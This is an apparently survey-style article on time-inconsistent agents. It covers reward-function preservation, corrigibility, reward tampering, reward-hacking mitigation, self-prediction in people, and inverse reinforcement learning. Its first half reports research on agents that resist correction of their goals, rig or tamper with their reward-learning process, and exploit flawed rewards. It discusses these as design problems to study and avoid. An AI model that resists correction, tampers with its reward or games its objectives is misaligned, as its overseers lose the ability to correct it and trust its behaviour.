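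The TI-considering agent cares about its later reward function only because that function influences its later actions. A later self with the same goal will take the actions the present self wants, so the agent tries to preserve its reward function. It can tolerate a change to the function if the change leads only to actions that are also best according to its present one. Preserving the function is a kind of precommitment, in which the agent gets its later selves to follow its plan by keeping their goal the same.

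Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had argued more generally that advanced AI systems will protect their goals. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By its original goal, this is worse than failing, because the agent now works against what it wanted. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would object even to the apparently harmless addition of checkers to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

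According to the same work, a system that guards its goals in this way may still accept a partial change to them if it faces shutdown or has become very short of resources. It judges the change by its present function, which ranks a successor that shares some of its goals above no successor.

Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour. A TI-ignoring agent does not foresee this, so the argument gives it no reason to protect its current goal.

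### Three assumptions

The claim that a TI-considering agent will only try to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions. Omohundro's talk includes exceptions that show how two of them can fail.

- **Private:** the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. It may also add a taste for revenge, even a costly one, to deter attackers. Storage can matter too, since a very large function takes up memory, and the agent might delete parts that it does not expect to use.
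- **Uninformative:** the reward function tells the agent nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may alter the function just to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.
- **State-based:** rewards depend on the state of the world, not on what the later reward functions are. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the length of time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. The best thing that agent can do is overwrite its function.

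The private and state-based assumptions alone are enough to make a TI-ignoring agent indifferent to its later reward function. It plans as if it would never see later reward functions, so it can't expect to learn anything from them.

Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions. The assumption that the agent's goals are private looks the hardest to meet for an agent that deals with people, since they can often infer its goals from its behaviour or its published design.

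### Foresight or openness to correction

Everitt and colleagues (2016) compared three agents that can rewrite themselves. The three correspond closely to the agents in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

| Name in 2016 | Closest later type | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | standard | seeks it | cares only about surviving to enjoy its scores |
| Ignorant | TI-ignoring | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
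| Realistic | TI-considering | avoids it | resists correction |

For the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is provably an optimal policy. For the ignorant agent, replacing one self-modification with another provably leaves the value of its plan unchanged, however badly the modified agent would then behave. A realistic agent makes only harmless changes, because every policy it adopts is still optimal by its original function.

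Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result and applied it to the agent's discounting as well as its utility function. But Hibbard's agent modified itself only if it strictly gained, and under that rule an ignorant agent does not modify itself either. The 2016 theorem for realistic agents holds regardless of how they break ties.

On this evidence, the 2016 paper favours the realistic agent. However, it measures performance by the original utility function, assuming that this function captures what the designers want. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the original function is wrong, so the TI-considering agent, which does best by that function, fails at the user's task. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues no longer recommend one type for all purposes. They say the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or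 to let the user change it.

Foresight helps protect an agent from accidents that would change its later behaviour. If a rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, it will behave differently afterwards, but a planner that ignores such changes accounts only for the collision's effect on its present route. Foresight also discourages changes that would make the agent pursue its task less well.

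The drawback is that the agent treats corrections to its reward function the same way as damage to it. The 2016 paper gives two further examples. An agent that is supposed to update its goal as it learns may modify itself to stop learning, because each update would lead its later selves away from its present goal. It may also switch off its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

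A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections, and its program is simpler. But it doesn't prepare for a change to its reward function, even one it could easily predict. Suppose the user will switch the reward from rocks to diamonds at step 10, whatever the agent does. The agent will spend the first nine steps on rocks. If a diamond is in its way, the agent may push it against the bottom edge of the grid. Because the agent can push but not pull, it can then never move that diamond up to the goal area, even after step 10, when delivering it would earn reward.

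A TI-considering agent that could not prevent the switch would prepare for it by hindering its later self. Its present reward function penalizes delivering the diamond, so it might push the diamond to the bottom edge to keep its later self from delivering it. Neither agent uses the time before the change to help its later self succeed.

A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to correction, so it has no reason to block the user. It also has no reason to keep correction possible, such as by keeping a path to the user clear or reporting a broken update link. If the quickest route to a rock would destroy the link, the agent would still take it. Designers who rely on such an agent have to maintain the means of correction themselves or reward the agent for doing so.

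### Learning a fixed target

An agent can plan for corrections without resisting them if it treats its goal as fixed but not yet fully known. Corrections are then evidence about the goal, and an agent that changes its estimate in response is learning, so its preferences are not time-inconsistent.

This works only if the agent can't influence what it will conclude. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the condition with three instructions to a new agent:

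- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the one that will be in the envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the one that would have been in the envelope in an hour if we had not switched you on.

An agent given the instruction about the coming hour can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. Under either of the other instructions, it can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so doesn't change its target.

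Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. A process meets a weaker condition, unriggable, if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. The agent's current estimate of the reward function then always equals the average of the estimates it may have later.

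Unriggability, the weaker condition, still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and gives it the goal of winning for its side. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will play one side while wanting the other to win. Each goal still has a probability of one-half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will choose the swap.

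To measure the effects, Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a grid where a child can ask its parents which career to pursue. A banker earns a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money, a doctor earns 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each career half weight if it asks nobody. A counterfactual agent pursues the career its mother would name if it went straight to her. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

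| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |

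In the top row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the money counts in full. In the middle row, the same agent avoids asking a question because it knows the answer would give it a less rewarding goal. The process in the bottom row is unriggable because each parent is equally likely to name either career, but the agent still influences the result by choosing whom to ask. If the agent knew only that its parents agreed, with either answer equally likely, the process would be uninfluenceable, and both agents would ask the father and obey.

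A riggable process can even make an agent choose an option that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child's mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. There is no penalty for walking, but there is a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because it then gets a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, whereas asking its father would lead to a reward of 1 as a doctor.

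Everitt and colleagues describe two uninfluenceable designs and their behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. A direct learner starts with a prior belief about what the user wants and updates it from the user's feedback. If it knows that the feedback is reliable, it visits the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right goal. A counterfactual learner pursues the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this reward function would favour diamonds and gather them.

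Direct and counterfactual learners can both plan for a coming correction, and uncertainty about the goal may make them more careful about irreversible actions. But both may also disregard a correction. A direct learner never observes the user's wishes, so its designer has to give it a model of how feedback relates to them. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss good feedback as uninformative. A counterfactual learner may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Either may also seek information too eagerly, for example by interrogating the user.

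A small programming error can turn a direct learner into a TI-ignoring agent if the program forms its best guess of the goal from the feedback so far and scores all future plans by that guess. To value learning, the program must score each imagined future by what the agent would have learned about the goal by the end of it.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while the agent runs. Designers therefore have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. To reduce this burden, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns a fixed target but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself, so it has no reason to prevent them. If the process causes trouble, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, which makes the agent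 an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

### Tests with learning agents

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment in which words on a grid set the reward function, and the agent could change it by pushing them. The function initially rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent got more reward by pushing the reward word so that rocks were rewarded, and then collecting rocks. A current-reward-function agent learned separate values for rocks and diamonds, acted on the values for whichever object the words currently rewarded, and did much better at collecting diamonds. Since the original function was correct, the experiment does not show how this agent would respond to a correction.

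Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the principle to deep reinforcement learning. Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. The agent keeps a model that predicts rewards, along with its usual Q-values. When a reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the program checks the experience before learning from it:

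1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one on the stored experiences and the other on the same experiences plus the new one.
2. Simulate how each copy would behave, and score both with the agent's present reward model and Q-values.
3. Store the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

In grid worlds, the program by default trains each copy for 5,000 steps and scores it on 20 simulated runs of 30 moves. Like a TI-considering agent, it predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values. But it applies these predictions only to what it learns. It chooses its actions as an ordinary learner would, so it does not avoid places where its values might change.

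The copies had to be trained for many steps. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent just before and after a single learning step, the check did not reliably prevent exploitation. One step hardly alters behaviour, and by the time the behaviour changes, the agent's values have changed too, so it endorses the new behaviour.

The tests of the method used four grid worlds and three simulated robots, all with flawed rewards. For example, a robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 frames, and in a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changed the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. With ten runs per task, ordinary learners exploited the flaws, while agents with the check performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

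The check may account for only part of the method's success. When the researchers removed it and froze the reward model after early training, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check made a clear difference in a grid world where a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Without the check, nine of ten runs did worse there than the worst run trained on the true reward. In a world where a bucket made every tomato look watered, the method worked only because the researchers gave the program an accurate model of the world for its simulations.

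Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's scores for both copies are within ε of their true values, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The agent therefore needs reasonably accurate scores before it encounters the flaw. In one grid world, 300 steps of training without access to the flaw were enough in every run, but with no such training the method did no better than an ordinary learner. On the robot tasks, the check made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

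In all these tasks, the early rewards were right and the surprising later ones were wrong. The check could also reject a genuine correction. If an agent had learned to value rocks and its designer then began to reward diamonds, learning from the new rewards would lead to behaviour that scores badly by the old values, so the program would discard those rewards. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences.

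## Whether experience makes a naive agent sophisticated

A naive agent assumes it will keep to its plans, and every plan it breaks is evidence against that assumption. If it faces the same problem many times and remembers what it did, it may learn to predict its own behavior correctly. Whether it does depends on how it uses the evidence and whether the problem has a last step. People get plenty of such evidence, yet many continue to overestimate their self-control.

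### Partial naivety

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, call an agent partially naive if it underestimates its bias, like the agents that Kleinberg and colleagues found can do as badly as naive ones. The definition compares the agent's true β with b, the value that it believes its β will have in every later period:

- Sophisticated: b = β
- Partially naive: b lies between β and 1
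- Naive: b = 1

The agent predicts that it will later choose as a sophisticated agent with bias b would. It then chooses its present action using its true β.

Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 has to do a task in one of the periods 0 to 5. The task takes an effort of 3 when the agent does it and brings a reward later. The reward is 20 if the agent acts in period 0, and 2 less for each period of delay. The agent gives later effort and rewards half weight, so putting the task off lowers the weighted effort by 1.5, and each period of delay lowers the weighted reward by 1. The agent is therefore willing to wait one period but not two.

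If b is above 0.6, the agent expects its next self to do the task at once. For a self with a β of 0.7, for example, the gain from waiting would be 0.9 and the loss 1.4. The agent therefore waits one period, makes the same prediction again, and eventually acts at the deadline. If b is below 0.6, it realises that its later selves will also be willing to wait, and it behaves exactly like a sophisticated agent.

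The threshold depends on the problem. If the reward fell by 2.9 per period instead of 2, even an agent that believed its β to be 0.51 would wait until the deadline. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for tasks without a deadline, severe procrastination requires some minimum naivety in any given problem, but that for every b above β, however close, there is a problem in which the agent procrastinates severely.

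They also show that an extra option can make a naive person do nothing at all. Take someone with β = 0.9 and a γ of 0.99 per day, who can complete only one of two tasks. The small task takes an effort of 10 and brings 2 a day from the next day on, for ever. The large one takes 100 and brings 5 a day. Today the person values them as follows:

| | Do it today | Do it tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Small task | 168.2 | 167.5 |
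| Large task | 345.5 | 351.9 |

If only the small task is available, the person does it today. If both tasks are available, the best plan is to do the large one tomorrow, and the next day the best plan is again to do it tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that an employee who would invest immediately in a pension plan with a single fund may never get round to choosing among several funds.

O'Donoghue and Rabin note in a footnote that these results require that the person does not fully learn from experience. They add that the results would still hold if the person came to recognise the problem in general but kept underestimating it in each case.

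### Replanning after seeing what one does

In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) model an initially naive agent that learns by facing the same stopping problem repeatedly. In a stopping problem, such as the task with a deadline, the agent decides only when to act. After each round, the agent notes what it would actually do in every period. In the next round, each self picks its best action, assuming that later selves will behave as they did in the last round.

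For the task with an effort of 3 and a reward that falls by 2, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Periods in which the agent would act | When it acts | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 (sophisticated) | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 7.5 |

At first every self waits, because each expects the next one to act. In round 1 the selves know that waiting leads to period 5. That is two or more periods away for the selves in periods 0 to 3, so they would act, while the self in period 4 would still wait. In round 2 the selves in periods 0 to 2 know that the next self would act, so they wait again. The self in period 3 knows that the next self would wait, so it still acts. After the fourth round every self's prediction is correct, so a fifth would change nothing.

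Hu and Zhou prove that a problem whose last period is T needs at most T − 1 rounds, which is four here. In the last period the agent has no choice, so the naive and sophisticated agents act the same. They also act the same in the period before, because the last action is already fixed. Each round then makes the behaviour correct in at least one more period, counting back from the end.

The proof requires the agent to know what it would do in periods it never reaches. In round 1 the agent acts in period 0, so it doesn't see how its later selves would have behaved. If it learned only from what happened, it would keep acting in period 0 and keep believing, falsely, that its later selves wait until the deadline, because nothing it experienced would contradict that belief. To reach the sophisticated strategy, it must also work out what it would have done, or sometimes delay on purpose to find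 out.

Learning can also leave the agent worse off. The naive person with the cinema ticket ends up at the third film, worth 8. After noticing this, the person goes to the second film in the next round and to the first, worth 3, in the round after that. The person ends up with a worse film each time, even though each change was the best response to what they had observed.

Hu and Zhou's main example is a gambler who may leave after any of a series of fair bets and gives too much weight to small chances of large gains or losses. Such a gambler may plan to leave when losing and then do the opposite. In their five-period example, a gambler who distorts probabilities strongly needs two rounds to become sophisticated, and after the first round decides not to start gambling. One who distorts them mildly needs one round. Hu and Zhou propose the number of rounds as a measure of how inconsistent preferences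 are, and conclude that stronger distortion takes longer to unlearn. But the two gamblers also differ in how fast their sensitivity to gains and losses fades, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distortion.

### Problems with no last step

Replanning against one's last policy is a form of policy iteration, which can lower values when preferences conflict. In the task with a deadline, the value to the first self fell from 7 to 5.5 in the second round. The process still ended well because the deadline fixed the last choice, which then determined the earlier ones one by one. An endless problem has no last choice to start from.

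*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) explains why the usual proofs that policy iteration converges do not apply under time inconsistency. Those proofs show either that the values keep rising towards a limit or that they get closer to the known optimal value. Under time inconsistency, the values may fall, and nobody knows beforehand which equilibrium the process should approach, or whether one exists.

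In their own proof, Huang and colleagues compare each round with the next. They show that the difference between successive values shrinks exponentially, so the values must approach a limit, and that the limiting policy is an equilibrium. The agent may start from any sufficiently smooth guess, whereas an earlier proof for an investor who dislikes variance required a first guess close to the equilibrium.

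The result holds in continuous time with a fixed end date, for an agent that gets the entropy bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent may influence the average direction in which the state moves but not the size of the random movements around it. That last condition excludes many investment problems, since buying more of a risky asset also adds randomness. Huang and colleagues extend the proof to problems with no end date if the agent discounts strongly enough.

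Cao and Wang's theorem for infinite-horizon problems in discrete time has a similar condition. It covers discount functions that are mixtures of exponentials, and the largest γ in the mixture must be small enough. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting does not meet this condition, because its mixture contains values of γ right up to 1. When the condition holds, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round.

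That factor gets worse as the entropy bonus gets smaller. A large bonus makes the rounds converge quickly, but to the equilibrium of a problem that differs noticeably from the original. A small bonus keeps the two problems close but requires even stronger discounting for convergence. Cao and Wang combine the errors from incomplete convergence and from the bonus in one bound on how much any self could still gain by departing from the policy after n rounds.

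They also show what can happen when the agent discounts too weakly. Their agent pays 2 for each step it stays in a certain state. Leaving costs 6, and after that the agent pays nothing. Its discount function is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t, which gives weights of 1, 0.50, 0.49, 0.485 and so on. These are almost the weights of a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 1/2 and γ = 0.99. What the agent prefers depends on what it expects of its later selves:

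| Later selves | Cost of leaving now | Cost of staying now |
|---|---|---|
| leave at the next step | 6 | 2 + 6/2 = 5 |
| nearly always stay | 6 | 2 + 51 = 53 |

(The 51 would be 99 if the later selves never left, but the entropy bonus makes them leave about 1% of the time.)

An agent that expects to leave at the next step stays now. When it notices that it stays every time, it leaves at once. When it notices that it now leaves at once, it goes back to staying. Cao and Wang prove that the process, started from an expected later cost of zero, settles into alternating between these two policies forever.

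The problem has exactly one equilibrium, in which the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.49 at each step. The expected later cost of staying is then about 4, so staying and leaving both cost about 6. But the rounds move away from this policy unless they start exactly on it. Near the equilibrium, an error in the expected later cost changes sign and grows more than tenfold with each round.

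The agent cycles because it revises its expectations so sharply. According to Cao and Wang's formulas, an agent that started the same way but moved its estimate only a twentieth of the way towards each new value would reach the equilibrium within a few dozen rounds. On this account, a person who changes their self-image slowly might end up with better predictions than one who revises it fully after every lapse.

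### Learning an equilibrium from data

In all these results, the agent knows how its environment works. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (June 2026) describes a method for an agent that has to learn this by trial and error in continuous time. The method adds correction terms to the reward, much as Lesmana and Pun do to the Bellman recursion. With the right corrections, the time inconsistency disappears and the equilibrium is the best policy for the corrected reward.

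The difficulty is that the corrections depend on the equilibrium itself. They contain forecasts of how the agent's behaviour will turn out, as judged from every date and state in which it might be making the judgement. The method therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecasts fixed. The problem then has consistent preferences, and the program changes the policy in the direction that most increases the corrected reward.
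2. Hold the policy fixed. The program updates the forecasts repeatedly until they match what the policy leads to.

Once neither step changes anything, no self can gain by departing from the policy. The policy is deterministic, so the method avoids the entropy bonus and the error that comes with it. To explore, the program tries small variations around its current action.

The paper proves that the repeated updates in the second step converge if the functions involved are smooth enough. It does not prove that alternating the two steps reaches an equilibrium, so the evidence for the whole method comes from two investment problems with known solutions. In the first, an investor weighs expected wealth against its variance, and after 10,000 episodes the learned policy was close to the exact one. But the program was given the mathematical form of the solution and had to find only the parameters.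 In the second, the investor tracks a target under non-exponential discounting. The program used neural networks whose structure reflected what was known of the solution, and again came close. But its policies varied noticeably more from run to run than those of a comparable program with exponential discounting.

This program becomes sophisticated because its designers made it keep forecasts for every possible self from the start, not because it detects that it has broken its plans. An ordinary naive learner has no such forecasts and, like the two-table agent in the two-state problem, can gather data indefinitely without correcting its assumption about its later choices.

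### What people learn about themselves

People are not bound to one learning rule, so they could in principle notice the pattern. Health club members have a good opportunity to do so, because they can see every month how often they went. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England clubs over about three years.

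Members who chose a full-price monthly contract, at over $70 a month, went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Four in five would have paid less with passes, and the average member lost about $600 over the whole membership.

On average, members let 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, and paid $187 in fees for that time. Cancelling took a letter or a visit to the club. A naive person who means to cancel next month would behave this way, like the agent that puts off its task until the deadline. A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee on purpose, because it makes each further visit free, which helps them go, but that does not explain the delay in cancelling.

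DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked 48 health club users in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month. They expected to go 9.5 times on average, while members of the three clubs went 4.17 times. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is indirect. It also cannot separate naivety about self-control from other kinds of optimism, such as expecting to have more free time. Pressure from sales staff could also explain much of the choice of contract.

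The data give some evidence on learning. Annual contracts expired after a year unless members renewed them. Members who renewed went 27% more often in their second year than all annual members had in their first, which suggests that people who rarely went had noticed this and dropped out. Monthly contracts continued until the member cancelled, and average attendance under them fell over time. Monthly members were also 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after the first year, even though they paid extra for the right to cancel at any time. Some of them may well have learned how rarely they went but remained naive about when they would cancel.

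Other people know enough about their bias to restrict their own future choices. In experiments that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002, people set themselves deadlines that carried a penalty, which a fully naive agent would see no reason to do. These deadlines improved their work, but less than some that the experimenters imposed. This fits partial naivety, since someone who underestimates a bias will tend to choose too weak a remedy.

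Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured both the bias and people's beliefs about it. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions of what they would choose when the time came largely missed this drop. One abstract of the paper reports that participants understood 9–18% of their bias, which corresponds to a b of about 0.97 or 0.98, close to full naivety.

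This design is stronger than the comparison with the mall, because the same people made the predictions and the choices. The bias found is much weaker than in the task with a deadline, where β was 1/2. With a β of 0.83, an agent that put off an effort of 3 for one period would gain only 0.51 and lose 1.66, so even a fully naive agent would do that task at once.

A direct test of learning has to compare people's predictions before and after they see their own behaviour. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about one's self*, had participants decide how much to work at a task on two fixed dates. In the week before each date, they predicted how much they would do and said whether they wanted to commit themselves. At the start they were biased towards the present and naive about it. After the first date they revised their predictions by about as much as the evidence justified. They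 did so even when the second date's task was of a different kind, which counts against the idea that people learn about their bias only case by case.

The experiment made the lesson unusually clear because participants stated a prediction and soon saw the result. Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down what they expect to do, and they can blame a lapse on a busy week. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann found that, before the first date, participants underestimated how much the experience would teach them. This may also hinder learning, because someone who expects to learn little has little reason to test a habit or a commitment, and so may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

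## Inferring what a time-inconsistent agent wants

An agent's choices depend on how it plans as well as on what it wants. At the gym, the naive agent buys a membership and the sophisticated agent goes home, even though they have the same rewards and discount function. To infer an agent's rewards from its behavior, an observer therefore also has to work out whether the agent is naive or sophisticated.

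Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It assumes a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions and looks for the rewards that would make the model act as the agent did.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed two purposes for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving artificial agents reward functions that lead to successful behaviour. If a program only has to copy an expert, wrong rewards do no harm as long as they produce the right actions. They matter more if the program is meant to help a person get what they want, because it will use those rewards to make its own plans.

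### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues study this problem using the example of a walker looking for somewhere to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A second, identical donut shop is slightly closer to the start, and a longer route reaches the café without passing the first shop. A naive walker sets out for the café by the short route but gives in and eats at the donut shop on the way. A sophisticated walker with similar preferences foresees this and takes the longer route.

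A simplified version with invented distances shows what each path reveals. Let the nearer donut shop be 5 steps from the start and the other one 6. The café is 9 steps away by the short route and 11 by the long one. At the last junction on the short route, the donut shop is 1 step away and the café 4. A donut is worth 10, and the walker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. What the walker does then depends on the value of the café:

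| Value of the café | Naive walker | Sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| below 16.7 | nearer donut shop | nearer donut shop |
| 16.7 to 20 | short route, ends at the other donut shop | nearer donut shop |
| 20 to 25 | short route, ends at the other donut shop | long route to the café |
| above 25 | short route to the café | short route to the café |

The limit of 25 comes from the choice at the junction, where a donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café is worth a fifth of its full value. The limit of 20 comes from the choice at the start, where the sophisticated walker compares the café, 11 steps away, with the nearer donut shop, 5 steps away.

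A walker with consistent preferences who makes no mistakes would take neither of the odd paths. It would go either to the nearer shop for a donut or straight to the café. An observer who sees a walker give in at the further shop can therefore conclude that the walker is either naive or made a mistake. If it is naive, it must value the café more than a donut, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donut when it reached the shop.

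Evans and colleagues make this reasoning exact with Bayes' rule. They describe a walker by its utilities, its discount rate k, its type, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, and how randomly it acts. The type can be naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. The probability of each description after seeing a path is then

P(description | path) ∝ P(path | description) × P(description)

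The program tries a grid of values for each property. For each combination of values, it calculates the probability of the path and multiplies it by the combination's prior probability. All values within a fixed range are equally likely under the prior.

One path rarely determines any property by itself, so the result is a set of possible combinations. In the simplified version, a sophisticated walker takes the long route only if k is above 1/3. With k = 0.5, the café must be worth between 18.6 and 20, and with k = 2, between 20.9 and 30. If the café were worth much more than the range for a given k, the walker could have taken the short route without giving in.

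An agent's false beliefs can also explain its behavior. Suppose a noodle shop on the long route is closed. A walker who goes that way and ends up at the café may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If the observer thinks the walker probably believed the shop was open, the path becomes evidence that the walker likes noodles.

### Choosing donuts and preferring the café

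Accounting for the type of planner can reverse the conclusion that an observer would draw from counting visits. In another example from Evans and colleagues, the same walker goes out three times, choosing donuts twice and the café once. Their program still gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. The one café visit is by the long route, which makes sense for a sophisticated walker who wants the café and expects to be tempted on the short route. A program that assumes consistent preferences infers that the walker prefers donuts, and has to treat the long walk as a random error.

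In the simplified version, for example, a sophisticated walker who values the café at 22 takes the long route when it is open. When that route is closed, the walker goes to the nearer donut shop, because the short route would end in a donut anyway. The number of donut visits therefore depends on how often the long route is closed.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it would be higher if the program's prior gave less weight to very random behaviour.

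Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, then saw the walker either give in or take the long way. They rated how plausible four explanations were. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the first path, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the second.

The second experiment left out the earlier walks and did not tell participants whether the walker knew which places were open. Participants explained the paths in their own words, 31 for the first path and 40 for the second. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a simple preference, such as liking one donut shop more than the other. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of utilities. If the café's value could be anything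 from 0 to 40 in the simplified version, only one in eight sophisticated walkers would take the long route.

In the third experiment, 50 people judged the three walks with two donut visits, and 54% said that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The experiments show that the program's inferences about familiar situations are much like people's. They can't show that the inferences are correct, because the walkers were drawings and had no real preferences.

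### Limits that more data cannot remove

The program could narrow down the walker's preferences partly because it assumed that only restaurants bring reward. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can learn without such assumptions if it has unlimited data and knows the agent's type and discount function. Their agents are slightly random and choose actions with higher Q-values more often.

The probabilities of such an agent's choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in each state, so adding the same number to every Q-value in a state does not change the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents in episodic problems, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action.

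This may sound harmless, but different reward functions with the same behaviour can call for different plans under another discount function. Applying a construction from their proofs to the gym gives an example. Add 20 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 40 from the reward for either action inside:

| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
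| Go home from inside | 0 | −40 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| **Values under hyperbolic discounting, k = 1** | | |
| From the entrance: buy, then go home | −1 | −1 |
| From the entrance: buy, exercise, enjoy | +1 | +1 |
| From inside: go home | 0 | −40 |
| From inside: exercise, enjoy | −1 | −41 |
| **Value under exponential discounting, γ = 0.95** | | |
| From the entrance: buy, exercise, enjoy | 10.9 | −7.1 |

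At the entrance, the immediate gain of 20 cancels the loss of 40 one step later, because the agent gives the later amount half weight. Inside, both options are worse by 40, so the agent still ranks them the same way. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents therefore behave identically under the two reward functions. But a program that plans for the agent with γ = 0.95 would send it to exercise under the original rewards and home under the altered ones, and no amount of watching the agent in this gym would reveal which plan is right.

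Skalse and Abate prove two general theorems of this kind, for all three types of agent. Both compare the discount function of the observed agent with the one that a program later uses for planning. They differ in what they require:

- **Any difference in discounting, in some environment.** If the two functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is an environment where every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the second discount function.
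- **A difference at the first step, in almost any environment.** If the functions already differ in how they treat a delay of one step, the same is true in every episodic environment where the agent's choices affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the end.

The second theorem requires d(1)/d(0) to differ between the two functions. This ratio is the share of its weight that an immediate reward keeps when delayed by one step. It is 50% for the hyperbolic agent at the gym and 95% for the exponential planner, so the theorem applies. With γ = 0.5, the exponential planner would also count 40 at the next step as 20 now, and the changes in the table would cancel for it too.

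The first theorem still applies in that case, because the functions differ at longer delays. A reward of 3 in two steps is worth 1 now to the hyperbolic agent and 0.75 to the exponential one. If the hyperbolic agent chooses between an immediate reward and one two steps away, adding 1 to the immediate reward and 3 to the delayed one doesn't change its choice. An observer therefore can't detect these additions, but they may change the exponential planner's choice.

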